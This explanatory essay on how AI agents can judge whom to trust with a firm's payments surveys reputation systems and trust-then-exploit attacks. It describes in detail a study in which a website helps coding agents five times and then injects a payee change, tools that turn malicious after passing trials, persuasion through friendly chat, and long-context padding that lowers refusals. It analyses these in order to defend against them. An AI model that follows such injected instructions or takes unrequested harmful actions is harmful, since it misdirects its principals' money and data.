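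All of this depends on future dealings resembling past ones. Tomas's 18 dealings were invoices for goods he had already delivered. He has never received a deposit from the firm, let alone one for an order that Maya has not placed. If the agent counts only deposits, he has no dealings, good or bad, and his score is 0.5. The main task is therefore to decide which past dealings are relevant, and the formula provides no way to do that.

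It also counts a £20 box of envelopes the same as £5,000 worth of desks, and it depends on someone having judged each dealing correctly. An inflated invoice that nobody noticed is recorded as a good dealing. The score also depends on the source staying the same, but Tomas may sell his business or run into debt. Hu and Rong recommend giving evidence less weight as it ages, and putting a source that is itself an AI agent back on probation when it gets a new model or owner. Reducing the weight of old evidence has little effect on a spotless record, though. If nine of Tomas's dealings took place last year and the agent gives those half weight, his score falls only to 0.94.

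Finally, the model assumes that a source's chance of dealing well does not depend on what it stands to gain. A swindler waiting for a payment worth stealing will have the same record as an honest supplier until that payment comes.

### Trust at second hand

Tomas uses a haulier, Rosa, who has never dealt with Maya's firm. If Rosa writes to the agent, it has no past dealings with her to count, but it has a record of Tomas, who knows her. Here trust begins to turn into reputation. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, describe trust as one party's own judgement and reputation as the shared opinion of a group.

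The email encryption program PGP, which dates from 1991, uses acquaintances to establish who owns a key. Its users sign each other's keys, forming what they call a web of trust. To decide whether a key is Rosa's, Maya's software looks for signatures on it from people whom Maya has marked as careful introducers. In GnuPG, a widely used free version, one signature from a fully trusted introducer is enough by default, or three from marginally trusted ones, and a chain of introductions may have at most five steps. The software records Maya's trust in Tomas as an introducer separately from whether a key is his, so she can be certain that she has his key and still think him careless about checking other people's. The signatures are evidence that the key is Rosa's, not that she is competent or reliable.

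EigenTrust does try to measure conduct. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed it in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (2003) for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. Each participant *i* takes the number of good downloads it has had from participant *j*, subtracts the bad ones and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides by its total for everyone, so that its ratings add up to 1. These ratings form a table *C*. The overall scores *t* come from repeating one step:

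*t* = (1 − *a*)*C*′*t* + *ap*.

In each round, every participant passes their current score to those they have rated, in proportion to the ratings. (*C*′ is the table with its rows and columns swapped, so that it adds up what each participant receives.) The results are then multiplied by 1 − *a*, and the remaining share *a* goes to a few participants, listed in *p*, whom the designers trusted from the start.

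In an example with three participants, Maya and Rosa have each rated only Tomas, and Tomas has rated the two women equally. Only Maya is trusted from the start, and *a* is 0.5, a high value that makes the scores settle quickly.

| Round | Maya | Tomas | Rosa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.563 | 0.375 | 0.063 |
| Settled | 0.583 | 0.333 | 0.083 |

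In the first round, Maya's whole score goes to Tomas and shrinks to 0.5, while she receives 0.5 as the starting participant. In the second, half of Tomas's score goes to Rosa and shrinks in the same way. Rosa ends with 0.083, although Maya has never heard of her. With *a* set to 0, the scores balance at 0.25 for Maya, 0.5 for Tomas and 0.25 for Rosa. Maya and Rosa tie because each counts only as someone who deals with Tomas. The ratings don't show that one of them owns the firm, so whoever fills in *p* has to supply that information.

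Tomas's 0.333 can't be compared with his 0.95, because EigenTrust's scores are shares of a fixed total, not probabilities that a dealing will go well. The shares fall as more people join. Maya's ratings must also add up to 1, so Tomas would receive her entire rating whether they had dealt once or 18 times.

Other systems limit how much trust each member can pass on. Advogato, a website for free-software developers started by Raph Levien in 1999, asked its members to certify each other. It then computed how much trust could flow to each account from a few trusted starting accounts. An account's capacity shrank with its distance from those starting accounts, and each account the system accepted used up one unit. A careless member could therefore bring in only as many bad accounts as that member's capacity allowed.

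*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea to agents that buy services from each other. Each link has a capacity in money. If Maya extends 300 to Tomas and Tomas extends 100 to Rosa, at most 100 of Maya's money can go to Rosa or to people whom only Rosa vouches for, however many of them she claims to know. A payment ties up capacity along its route. Good or neutral feedback frees that capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 invented identities, losses stayed within the limit. Rosa's 100 is the most that the firm can lose if she turns out to be a thief, which may be more useful to an agent holding someone else's money than a prediction of how she will behave.

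All these systems rely on trust passing from one party to the next, and often it shouldn't. Suppose Tomas writes that Rosa is a punctual haulier. His opinion is useful if he has used her often, can tell good haulage from bad and gains nothing by praising her. Being a good supplier doesn't make him a good judge of other people, although EigenTrust gives more weight to the ratings of anyone whose own files were good. If three suppliers recommend Rosa but are all repeating what Tomas told them, the agent should count that as one recommendation.

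Even a perfect recommendation does not give anyone authority. Tomas can vouch for Rosa's skill because he has watched her work, but under the handoff rule of Lampson and colleagues, he cannot give her permission to order payments because he does not have that permission himself. If he writes that Rosa now handles payments for Maya, his reputation gives the agent at most a reason to ask Maya whether that is true.

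### Memory files, registries and signed dealings

Many agents keep their history with people in memory files. A note such as "Tomas: trusted supplier" leaves out how many dealings there were and what they were about, so a later session may rely on it when deciding whether to pay him a deposit. Anyone who can get text into the file can also make themselves look more trustworthy.

Models can introduce mistakes without any attacker. In a pilot study by Debnath and colleagues, GPT-4o assessed the relationship between a professor and a would-be doctoral student over five conversations, carrying a summary of its earlier assessment into each new round. Its assessments were broadly sensible, and it judged trust to be strained after the student missed his deadlines. But after the first conversation, it credited the professor with advice he had not given. The study is small and GPT-4o is now an old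 model, but an error like this in a memory file becomes part of the history, and the agent can check it against the original messages only if it has kept them.

A shared registry would let agents learn from each other's dealings. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed one in *ERC-8004* for public blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers hold in common. It has separate registers for agents' identities, feedback, and independent checks of their work. In the first draft, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to leave feedback afterwards. The version that went live in January 2026 is looser, and according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), anyone except the agent's own owner or operators can file feedback without having dealt with the agent. Each piece of feedback consists of a positive or negative number and up to two free-form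 labels.

By 13 May 2026, the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues examined held 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The numbers in these records had no common meaning, since some were marks out of 5, some were marks out of 100, and 730 were revenue figures. Records labelled "review" used both marking scales.

The registry can return a plain average of these records, and a single entry can shift that average to any value. To move an average of *m* over *n* records to a target τ, an attacker files the value (*n* + 1)τ − *nm*. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, so one entry of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. A beta estimate, by contrast, counts one bad report as one bad dealing. The designers expected outside services to filter the reviewers and compute better scores, but Xiong and colleagues found that no service for rating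 the reviewers yet existed. A better formula would not make up for the weak evidence either, since more than 98 per cent of the records cite neither a payment nor a task, as Zhang and colleagues note, drawing on the same study.

TrustChain deals with that problem by having both parties sign a record of each dealing. One party signs a proposal that describes the dealing, and the other signs a matching agreement. Each adds its half to its own chain of records, in which every entry contains a digest of the one before. Tomas could not invent a dealing with Maya, because he would need her signature, and if he left one out, her half would show the omission. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026), an experimental draft submitted to the body that standardises internet protocols, describes how to turn these records into scores.

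The score is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1. Connectivity is the flow that reaches a participant from trusted starting nodes, divided by 3. Integrity is the share of the participant's chain that comes before the first fault. Diversity is the number of different partners divided by 5, capped at 1. In the draft's worked example, Alice is a starting node who has had two dealings with Bob, and Bob has had one with Carol. Bob receives the full flow of 1 and has two partners, so he scores 1/3 × 1 × 2/5 = 0.133. Carol receives half the flow and has one partner, so she scores 0.5/3 × 1 × 1/5 = 0.033.

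Tomas, who stands between Maya and Rosa, is in the same position as Bob, and the figure is an odd summary of two faultless years. An ordinary participant can never score above one third, because the draft defines the flow as a share between 0 and 1 and then divides it by 3, though Iftode attributes the low scores to the small size of the network. A more serious weakness is that every signed dealing adds to the flow, whether it went well or badly. The two signatures prove that Tomas delivered something to Maya, but they would raise his score just as much if he had been late every time.

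The draft treats Lena differently. It records a delegation separately, with a list of permitted actions and an expiry at most 30 days away, which keeps her authority separate from anyone's reputation. But it also gives a delegate a trust score equal to the delegator's score divided by the number of active delegations. If Maya is a starting node and Lena is her only delegate, Lena scores 1.0 on her first day. If Maya then appoints an auditor, Lena's score drops to 0.5 without her having done anything. A program that used only the scores would rank her far above Tomas and have no way to detect that his score came from his record while hers came from being appointed.

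### Judging each message as it arrives

An agent can also build a record of a source from what it writes. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of agents that solve problems together. The system passes each message through a language model and measures the model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly it draws on each piece of text. Six small classifiers use these weights to estimate whether the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The system blocks messages that fail and keeps a tally for each agent. It removes an agent from the team if more than 80 per cent of that agent's messages over the last 20 queries have failed.

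In the main tests, the filter caught between 77 and 90 per cent of malicious messages. The tally flagged every malicious agent and no honest ones. In one test, a team answered physics questions while an attacker altered messages to make the team refuse its tasks. The attack succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time with no defence, 23.5 per cent with the filter, and 1.4 per cent when the system also removed agents.

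These attackers misbehaved persistently, but He and colleagues also discuss agents that behave well at first to build up trust. They argue that the filter would block most of the harmful messages and that the tally would expose such agents once they changed course, but they did not test this. Their threshold makes the claim about the tally doubtful. An agent that sends one message per query is removed only once at least 17 of its last 20 messages have failed, so one that sends a harmful message every fifth time would never reach the threshold. Only the filter would then protect against it, and in these tests the filter let through roughly one malicious message in ten at best and nearly one in four at worst.

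A team answering physics questions can recover from a few bad messages, but one may do serious harm if Maya's agent acts on it, because a bank transfer is hard to reverse. Hu and Rong make the general point that reputation lags behind conduct and cannot prevent a first catastrophe. The six classifiers also don't assess what matters most about an instruction, which is whether the sender has the right to give it. "Please pay the attached invoice to the account below" can be clear, relevant, logical and well written even when the sender has no right to ask.

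### Recognising the same party again

A record of dealings is useful only if the agent knows whose record it is. A simple way to recognize a returning party is trust on first use, a method used by SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The first time a user connects to a machine, SSH shows a short form of the machine's key and, if the user accepts it, stores the key. If the machine later presents a different key, SSH warns the user.

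Maya's agent could do the same with suppliers. It would store the key that signed Tomas's first invoice and check every later message against it. A match proves that whoever signed the message holds that key. The agent relies on Tomas because the holder of that key has always delivered, through 18 good dealings since the first invoice, so it doesn't need to establish his legal identity. When a message with new bank details arrives in his name, the agent can at least tell whether it comes from the party it has been dealing with.

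The method gives no protection at first contact. This does limited harm with a new supplier if the first orders are small, but it would be a disaster with the owner, Maya, because the agent would take an impostor who wrote first for her. Someone therefore still has to install her key by hand.

Keys also change for innocent reasons. If Tomas buys a new laptop, the agent sees the same change of key that it would see in an attack. In TrustChain, the old and new keys both sign a record of the change, and the history carries over. If Tomas has lost the old key, he starts again with no history, and if a thief has copied it, the thief can move two years of good dealings to a key of his own. An owner can also transfer an identity openly. ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and Xiong and colleagues traced one account that had received 6,975 of them and passed 6,909 on to other addresses.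 This seems to have been a platform giving identities to its users, but the same mechanism would let someone buy an agent's name together with its reviews.

### What a signature cannot notice

History is most useful when a valid signature can't show whether its owner gave the order. Suppose malware on Maya's computer uses her key to order a transfer of 9,000 to a foreign account at three in the morning. Maya has unlimited authority over her own money, so the tool gate lets the order through. But none of her 200 earlier orders to the agent sent money to a new payee at night. The beta estimate works here too, if we count night-time transfers to new payees instead of good dealings, and it gives a 1 in 202 chance that the next order is such a transfer. The agent therefore has good reason to ask Maya before it pays.

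The agent can check Lena's orders against the ledger in a similar way. To find out whether the firm owes the 1,500 she wants to send to a new payee, it can look for a purchase order, a delivery note or an earlier payment of the same bill.

Most unusual orders will be genuine. Suppose Maya gives 2,000 orders over ten years and a thief sends one more. A check that questions 2 per cent of her genuine orders will interrupt her about 40 times for a chance of catching one theft. That is worthwhile if each interruption is a short phone call, but not if the agent refuses to pay. The agent should not ask through the computer that sent the order, since a thief may control it. A call to the number Maya gave when she set the agent up would probably reach her, and she could then confirm a genuine order, even one to buy a van abroad at three in the morning.

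## Earning trust in order to misuse it

Suppose Maya's agent pays small deposits to any supplier with a good enough record. This is convenient for honest suppliers, but a dishonest one could deliver a few boxes of envelopes on time, ask for a deposit and disappear with the money. If a good record makes an agent more compliant, a thief can behave well at first in order to steal later.

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models cases where one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The second party becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or useful services, and in some situations it then benefits from exploiting that reputation.

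### When helping first pays

Let *p*₀ be the chance that a harmful request succeeds when its source has given no help, and *p*ₖ the chance after *k* genuine helps. Let *G* be the attacker's gain from success and *c* the cost of one help. Helping first is worthwhile when

(*p*ₖ − *p*₀)*G* > *kc*.

The left side is the extra gain the attacker can expect from having helped, and the right side is what the attacker gave up to help. We subtract *p*₀ because the attacker could have made the request without helping at all. If history has no effect on the agent, *p*ₖ equals *p*₀ and helping gains the attacker nothing, however large the prize.

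The cost of helping can be very low. A website with useful advice costs about the same to run whether ten agents read it or ten thousand, so the cost per victim falls towards zero as more agents read it. Tomas makes a profit on each honest order, so his *c* is negative, and he would build up a good record even if he never meant to misuse it. The prospect of losing the firm's business restrains him from cheating. If he makes 60 on each order and the firm orders nine times a year, stealing a deposit of 500 would cost him 540 in lost profit within a year, unless he is about to close his shop.

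Dishonest sellers in online markets have used this and other openings. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (2013) describes several that the researchers Kerr and Cohen had studied. In an "exit", a seller who plans to leave the market cheats because he no longer needs his good reputation. In "value imbalance", a seller is honest in small sales and then cheats on a very large one, which works if every rating counts the same. "Reputation lag" is the delay before bad ratings appear, during which a seller can keep cheating. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) includes all three in simulated markets where language models buy and sell.

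### A website that helps before it attacks

In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use a website to earn the trust of coding agents, which can browse the web, run programs and operate a firm's internal systems. The attacker controls only a public website. The agent receives an ordinary office task, such as reconciling invoices, searches for guidance and finds the site. Five pages give correct help with the task and describe the result to expect, so the agent can check that the advice worked. The sixth page tells the agent to do something the user never requested, such as changing the account that receives a payment, and presents it as the next step of the task. It supports this with official-looking branding and with claims about rules and deadlines that the agent cannot check.

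The researchers built 56 simulated business environments by combining eight kinds of office work with seven kinds of harm. An attack counted as successful only if the harmful change took effect on the server, whatever the agent reported, in at least one of up to two attempts. The attack worked in 48 environments against Codex running GPT-5.5 (85.7 per cent), in 38 against ZCode running GLM-5.3-Flash (67.9 per cent) and in 34 against QwenCode running Qwen3.7-Plus (60.7 per cent). Its average success rate was 71.4 per cent, compared with averages between 19.6 and 32.1 per cent for four older kinds of prompt injection that gave no help first. When the site gave only genuine help, no agent took the harmful action.

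The breakdown by type of harm is less clear than these totals. Xu and colleagues report that all three agents sent unauthorised messages in the firm's name in all eight relevant environments, but they also report that ZCode resisted nearly all such attacks.

To measure the effect of the help, they varied the number of helpful pages for two of the agents. They did the same with two of the older attacks, EIA and EVA. EIA adapts its instruction to the surrounding page, and EVA refines its wording through repeated trials. The table shows the percentage of environments in which each attack succeeded.

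| Attack | Codex, no help | Codex, five helps | ZCode, no help | ZCode, five helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues' attack | 25.0 | 85.7 | 37.5 | 67.9 |
| EIA | 23.2 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 55.4 |
| EVA | 14.3 | 32.1 | 25.0 | 51.8 |

On Codex, five helps raised the chance of success by 0.607. The attacker comes out ahead if 0.607*G* > 5*c*, so the gain must exceed about 8.2 times the cost of one help. On ZCode, where the chance rose by 0.304, the gain must exceed about 16.4 times that cost. If each help cost the attacker 20, the gain would have to exceed about 165 on Codex or 330 on ZCode, so a stolen deposit of 500 would be enough on either. These figures assume the attacker gets a second attempt, as in the experiment.

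The attacker also needs to know how the firm does the task, what the agent will search for and which optional feature of the firm's system he can misrepresent as compulsory. But he would need to know most of this even if he attacked without helping first, and he can reuse the site against any firm with the same software.

An attacker does not need to control a search engine. Xu and colleagues put harmless versions of their guides on the public web and let ZCode search through Bing. It found the intended site for 46 of the 56 tasks and followed the guide for 43. Similar pages had ranked higher in the ten cases where it did not find the site.

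### What else grows with the number of helps

After a site has helped an agent five times, the agent has a better record to judge it by. The agent has also read more text, finished most of its task and followed five sets of instructions in a row. Any of these other changes could make it more compliant, even if it has made no judgement about the site.

Length alone can change how often agents refuse. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens of filler. When the filler was random text, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5 per cent to about 40 per cent. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80 per cent to about 10 according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting rate according to the main text. Six web pages would normally come to far fewer than 200,000 tokens, but Grok's refusal rate had already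 begun to fall after 5,000.

Xu and colleagues do not describe a control for length. One such control would have one site help the agent five times and an unfamiliar site make the harmful request. If agents complied just as often, the requesting site's record could not be the reason.

Another of their experiments also casts doubt on simple trust as an explanation. They kept the five helps but removed one persuasive element at a time. Without the claims about official policy, success on Codex fell from 85.7 to 12.5 per cent, and no version with a missing element did better than 29.0 per cent. The complete attack had achieved 25.0 per cent with no help, so on Codex the five helps achieved little unless every persuasive element was present. ZCode was less sensitive, with success rates of 41 to 54 per cent after the same changes. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason why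 help alone achieved little on Codex, reporting that models made poor use of past interactions in deciding whom to trust and relied heavily on superficial cues in the current context.

There is better evidence that some models respond to a record. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had teams of four agents play a series of games in which they had to give a four-part password to escape. Each agent knew one part. It could pay a coin to check another part, and an agent that offered a wrong password died. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script that determined when it was right. When the scripted agent was always right, four of the six models made about 60 to 85 per cent fewer checks than copies of themselves with no memory of earlier games. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, made 1.3 checks a game, compared with 4.9 without memory.

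Length cannot easily explain Chen's result. GPT-5.1 made 0.4 checks a game with a partner that was always right, but 1.2 when the partner had made a single mistake in the first game. It carried memories of earlier games in both cases, so their content must have mattered. Still, checking a reliable partner less often is sensible, and it is a much smaller step than letting a website decide where a firm's money goes.

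An attacker benefits from helping first whether the agent later complies because of trust, the length of the context, or a tendency to finish what it has started. The cause matters more to the defender, because telling an agent to ignore a site's good record will not solve the problem if long contexts make it less cautious.

### Friendly conversation and well-behaved tools

An attacker may be able to earn a model's trust through friendly conversation, without giving any real help. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025), two copies of the same model exchanged three rounds of friendly conversation. One copy then tried to change the other's answer to either a contentious yes-or-no question or a question about which of two politicians had done more good. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 changed their answers more often after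 the friendly exchange, even though the researchers used the same persuasive messages in every condition.

They also changed their answers more often when their standing instructions described an existing relationship with the other model. Such a description adds little text, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models are now old, and changing an opinion is much less serious than making a payment. But friendly messages take almost no effort to produce, so under the break-even condition even a small rise in compliance would make them worth sending.

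Maya could not discover this weakness by asking her agent how much it trusts Tomas. Buyl and colleagues also gave the models a standard psychological questionnaire about trust, and across the different ways of building trust, the scores had either little correlation with how easily the models were persuaded or a strongly negative one. Building trust did not always make the models invest more money either. In investment games with larger sums, DeepSeek-V3 invested less after the trust-building than before it.

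Tools can also behave well in trials and do harm later. Agents often use tools that other people run and whose inner workings they cannot see. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,970 test episodes in which an agent tries out a tool three times and then proposes a final call. A malicious tool looks the same from outside as a safe one and gives plausible answers during the trials. It does harm only if the final call meets hidden conditions, for example if the call exports data with cross-checking switched off.

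Three existing defences accepted every malicious final call. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge with the full record, accepted 22.2 per cent of them and rejected 80.4 per cent of the harmless calls. Yan and colleagues then trained models to assess the final call together with a structured summary of the tool's earlier behaviour. The best model accepted 4.2 per cent of malicious calls and rejected 5.0 per cent of harmless ones. On unfamiliar tools, the method accepted 2.4 per cent of malicious calls but rejected 25.5 per cent of harmless ones.

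The tool's history helped these models. In a comparison using Llama 3.1, a version that saw only the final call rejected 89.0 per cent of harmless calls, against 18.8 per cent for a version that also saw the history. But the malicious tools had already shown signs of misbehaviour. In one published example, two of the three trials showed that a checksum, a short number used to detect changes in data, no longer matched. A more careful attacker would leave no such evidence. The website in Xu and colleagues' study gave five pages of correct advice, so checking those pages more closely would have revealed nothing bad about it.

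### Action-authorization separation

Xu and colleagues propose a defence called action-authorization separation, under which helpful web content can never authorise a sensitive action. The firm lists its sensitive operations and who may order each one. Before carrying out a listed operation *a*, the agent makes three checks:

Allow(*a*) = Source(*a*) ∧ Necessity(*a*) ∧ Authorization(*a*).

The source check passes if the action originates with the user or a system rule, or the user has explicitly endorsed it. The necessity check passes if the goal can't be reached safely without the action. The authorization check passes if the firm's table permits that party to order that operation. The agent may act only if all three pass. None of the checks depends on a site's past helpfulness, so if the agent applies them correctly, *p*ₖ and *p*₀ are both zero and a site gains nothing by helping first.

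The researchers compared this defence with four others. One ranks instructions by source, one checks identifiers against a trusted registry, and the other two are versions of CaMeL and StruQ, which are designed to keep outside data from being treated as commands. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Codex, attack success | Codex, tasks completed | ZCode, attack success | ZCode, tasks completed |
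|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 94.6 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| Instruction ranking | 12.5 | 83.9 | 17.9 | 69.6 |
| Registry check | 17.9 | 92.9 | 12.5 | 91.1 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 83.9 | 14.3 | 94.6 |
| StruQ | 8.9 | 80.4 | 21.4 | 94.6 |
| Action-authorization separation | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The comparison is not entirely fair to the other defences, because Xu and colleagues implemented every defence as instructions in the prompt. CaMeL was designed to control the flow of data from outside the model, so a prompt that describes its rules is much weaker. No attack succeeded in the 56 environments, but the true success rate could still be up to about 5 per cent, and the researchers report no attempt to redesign the attack to defeat their own defence.

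The benchmark favours the new defence in a more basic way. Every environment guarantees that the agent can finish its task without the harmful action, so a correct necessity check rejects every attack. The other two checks also reject every attack, because the request always comes from an outside website with no permissions. The results therefore can't show whether the defence needs all three checks, or how well it would work if one of them were wrong.

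Suppose the firm urgently needs paper, only Tomas has any in stock, and he won't deliver it without a deposit. The deposit is now necessary, so only the source and authorization checks can stop the agent from paying without Maya's approval. Or suppose Maya tells the agent to free storage space by deleting an old archive, when it could buy more space instead. Read literally, the formula blocks her own order because a safe alternative exists. The 100 per cent completion rate is weak evidence about such cases, since no benchmark task required a sensitive action.

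The source check can also fail, because the attack works by making the agent treat the website's request as part of the user's task. The agent may then record Maya as the source of the action, and the authorization check will look up her permissions instead of the website's. A tool gate could enforce the table reliably only if it had a record of where the request came from that did not depend on the agent's own account.

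### The XZ Utils backdoor

The best-known recent case of earning trust to misuse it involved people. XZ Utils is a free compression program that many Linux systems include, and Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent in a harmless patch, a small change to the code. Useful patches followed. In spring 2022 other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Collin explained that his time and health were limited. In June he described Jia Tan as "practically a co-maintainer already".

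By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the project's code directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time. Almost a year later, in February 2024, Jia Tan hid malicious code in the project's test files, then published a release that activated it. On some Linux systems, the attacker could send hidden commands through SSH, the remote login program, and run them without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered the backdoor while investigating why SSH was using so much processing power. He made it public on 29 March 2024, before the affected versions had spread widely.

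The signatures on the malicious xz releases gave no warning. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed those releases. On a mailing list for Fedora, a version of Linux, Björn Persson noted that the same key had apparently signed older releases too. He thought that either the attacker had been preparing for a long time or somebody had stolen an honest developer's key and accounts, and a valid signature was consistent with both.

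Jia Tan had legitimate permission to publish releases, as Feross Aboukhadijeh, the founder of the security company Socket, pointed out in a report by Duo. Collin had granted that permission because of Jia Tan's good work, but nobody had authorised a backdoor. In the TanStack attack of 2026, by contrast, the intruder had to steal a login token before publishing anything.

This is a problem for the seemingly safe way to use history, in which a principal looks at someone's record and then decides to delegate. Maya would be doing this if she let suppliers with two clean years draw deposits. Her permission would give them genuine authority, but a patient thief could still qualify for it. Jia Tan programmed for 28 months, from the first patch to the attack, for a chance at secret access to a very large number of computers. When the possible gain is that large, the break-even condition holds even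 if the help takes a lot of work and improves the odds only slightly.

Examining the release more closely might have revealed more than examining Jia Tan's record. According to Cox, the published package contained a malicious build script that was missing from the public source code. That alone was not suspicious, because packaging normally adds files. But a second person could have found the change by comparing the added script with the usual version, without forming any opinion of Jia Tan.

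### Caps, decay and fresh confirmation

A cap limits what someone can obtain on the strength of their history. If Maya allows deposits of up to 500, a thief can gain at most 500 from her firm, as long as the cap applies to the total outstanding rather than to each deposit.

Caps on how much to risk with someone work best when they depend on the size of past dealings. In an example from *Evaluating Reputation Systems for Agent Mediated e-Commerce* (2013), a seller completes five honest sales of 700 each and then cheats on one of 2,000. The paper proposes lowering a seller's reputation more for cheating on a larger sale. That warns later buyers, but the cheated buyer has already lost 2,000. If each buyer had refused to risk more than the largest sum the seller had already handled honestly, the seller could have taken only 700.

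Whether a cap removes the incentive depends on the cost of helping. With the Codex figures and a cost of 20 per help, a cap below about 165 would make the five helps not worth their cost. Tomas profits from his honest orders, so a cap cannot make building trust unprofitable for him. It does limit the firm's loss, and it may keep the amount he could steal below the value of the future business he would forfeit. A website that attacks a thousand firms can collect a small sum from each, so a cap that makes one theft hardly worthwhile may still leave the whole scheme profitable.

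Some actions can't be capped by amount. Sending out the customer list once exposes all of it, and deleting an archive may be irreversible. For these actions, the equivalent of a cap is a rule that no history, however long, is enough to permit them.

Decay gives old dealings less weight, so a thief has to keep dealing honestly to maintain a reputation. Suppose each new dealing reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. Their total weight can then never exceed that of ten fresh dealings, so a supplier with years of orders has little advantage over one with a few dozen. Decay would not have stopped Jia Tan, who was still contributing when the attack began.

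Decay also makes an agent forget bad conduct. Under the same decay rule and beta estimate, a supplier with a long honest record scores about 0.92. One theft lowers the score to 0.83, and ten honest orders then raise it to 0.89. To avoid this, a designer can let bad dealings fade more slowly than good ones, or not at all.

*ReDS* (2012), which presents a reputation system for networks of computers that look up data for each other, argues that attackers who alternate between good and bad behaviour lose chances to attack, either while they rebuild their scores or because their scores stay low. This argument holds only if the attacker needs many small successes. A thief who wants one large payment doesn't need to rebuild his score after taking it.

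Language models may also check a partner less when its failures are far apart. In Chen's game, after the scripted partner failed twice in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 per cent of its checks at that partner in the games where it was right. When the two failures were far apart, the figure was 24 per cent, about the same as after a single failure. If the same holds in business, a supplier who spaces out false invoices will attract less scrutiny than one who sends them together. Keeping a simple count of failures outside the model would avoid this problem.

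Under fresh confirmation, the agent asks a principal whenever a source makes a kind of request that the source's record does not cover. *ReputationPro* (2013) points out that overall scores ignore what the next transaction involves, and fresh confirmation makes up for this weakness. After 18 correct invoices from Tomas, the agent would still handle the nineteenth as usual. If he requested a deposit or a change of bank details, the agent would need Maya's approval and would have to contact her through a channel that Tomas does not control.

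This would have interrupted the attacks in Xu and colleagues' study. Help with reconciling invoices is no precedent for changing a payee, so the agent would have had to ask before the sixth page could do any harm. But the agent must classify requests by their effects. Yan and colleagues' malicious tools did their damage through the interface the agent had just tried out, with different settings, so an agent that counted every call to a tool as the same kind of request would never ask.

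Checking takes time, and too much of it can do damage. In Chen's game, Gemini 2.5 Flash still checked almost six times a game even when its partner was always right. It had the lowest score in every scenario with an unreliable partner, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from the penalty for failing to decide. The game's penalty for delay is unusually harsh, but a firm that confirms every routine invoice will also pay its suppliers late. If Maya receives thirty questions a day, she may start approving them without reading them.

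Her answer is also only as reliable as her judgement of the source. If a system had asked Collin to confirm the February 2024 release, he might well have agreed, because he had worked with Jia Tan for two years and believed the work was good. For an action with such wide effects, it would be safer to require approval from a second person who had examined the release and had no history with Jia Tan.

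## Why newcomers are distrusted, and what it costs them

A supplier who steals a deposit from Maya's firm ruins his record with it, but that hardly matters to him if he can write to the agent next week under a new name and be treated like any other stranger. Researchers call shedding a bad record this way whitewashing. Because of it, an agent that rewards good records has to treat everyone without a record, including honest newcomers, worse than it otherwise would.

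Under the beta estimate, a stranger scores 0.5, while a supplier with one good dealing and three bad ones scores 2/6, or 0.33, so he can raise his score by changing his name. Maya could change the formula to *s*/(*s* + *f* + 2), which gives a stranger 0 and Tomas 0.90. Nobody could then raise his score just by starting again. But after one more good dealing, the bad supplier would still score higher under a new name, with 1/3, or 0.33, than under his old one, with 2/7, or 0.29. A low starting score is therefore not enough, and taking a new name must also mean giving up something that a cheat can't easily earn back.

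### The price of free names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much newcomers must lose by being distrusted. In their model, a large group of players pair off at random in each round, and each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fixed share of the players, α, leave and the same number of new ones arrive. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can take a new name for free, and nobody can tell those who do from real newcomers.

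When players can't change their names, they can easily sustain cooperation by cooperating with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. The threat of one bad round is enough to deter cheating. When players can change names freely, a cheater can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. In theory, the players could still deter cheating by agreeing that after a single betrayal everyone will cheat from then on, but one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would then end all cooperation.

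In a sturdier arrangement, newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players need to cheat newcomers about 58 per cent of the time to make an old name worth keeping. The average gain per round is 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. This comes to about 0.95 instead of 1 when a tenth leave, and about 0.86 when a quarter leave.

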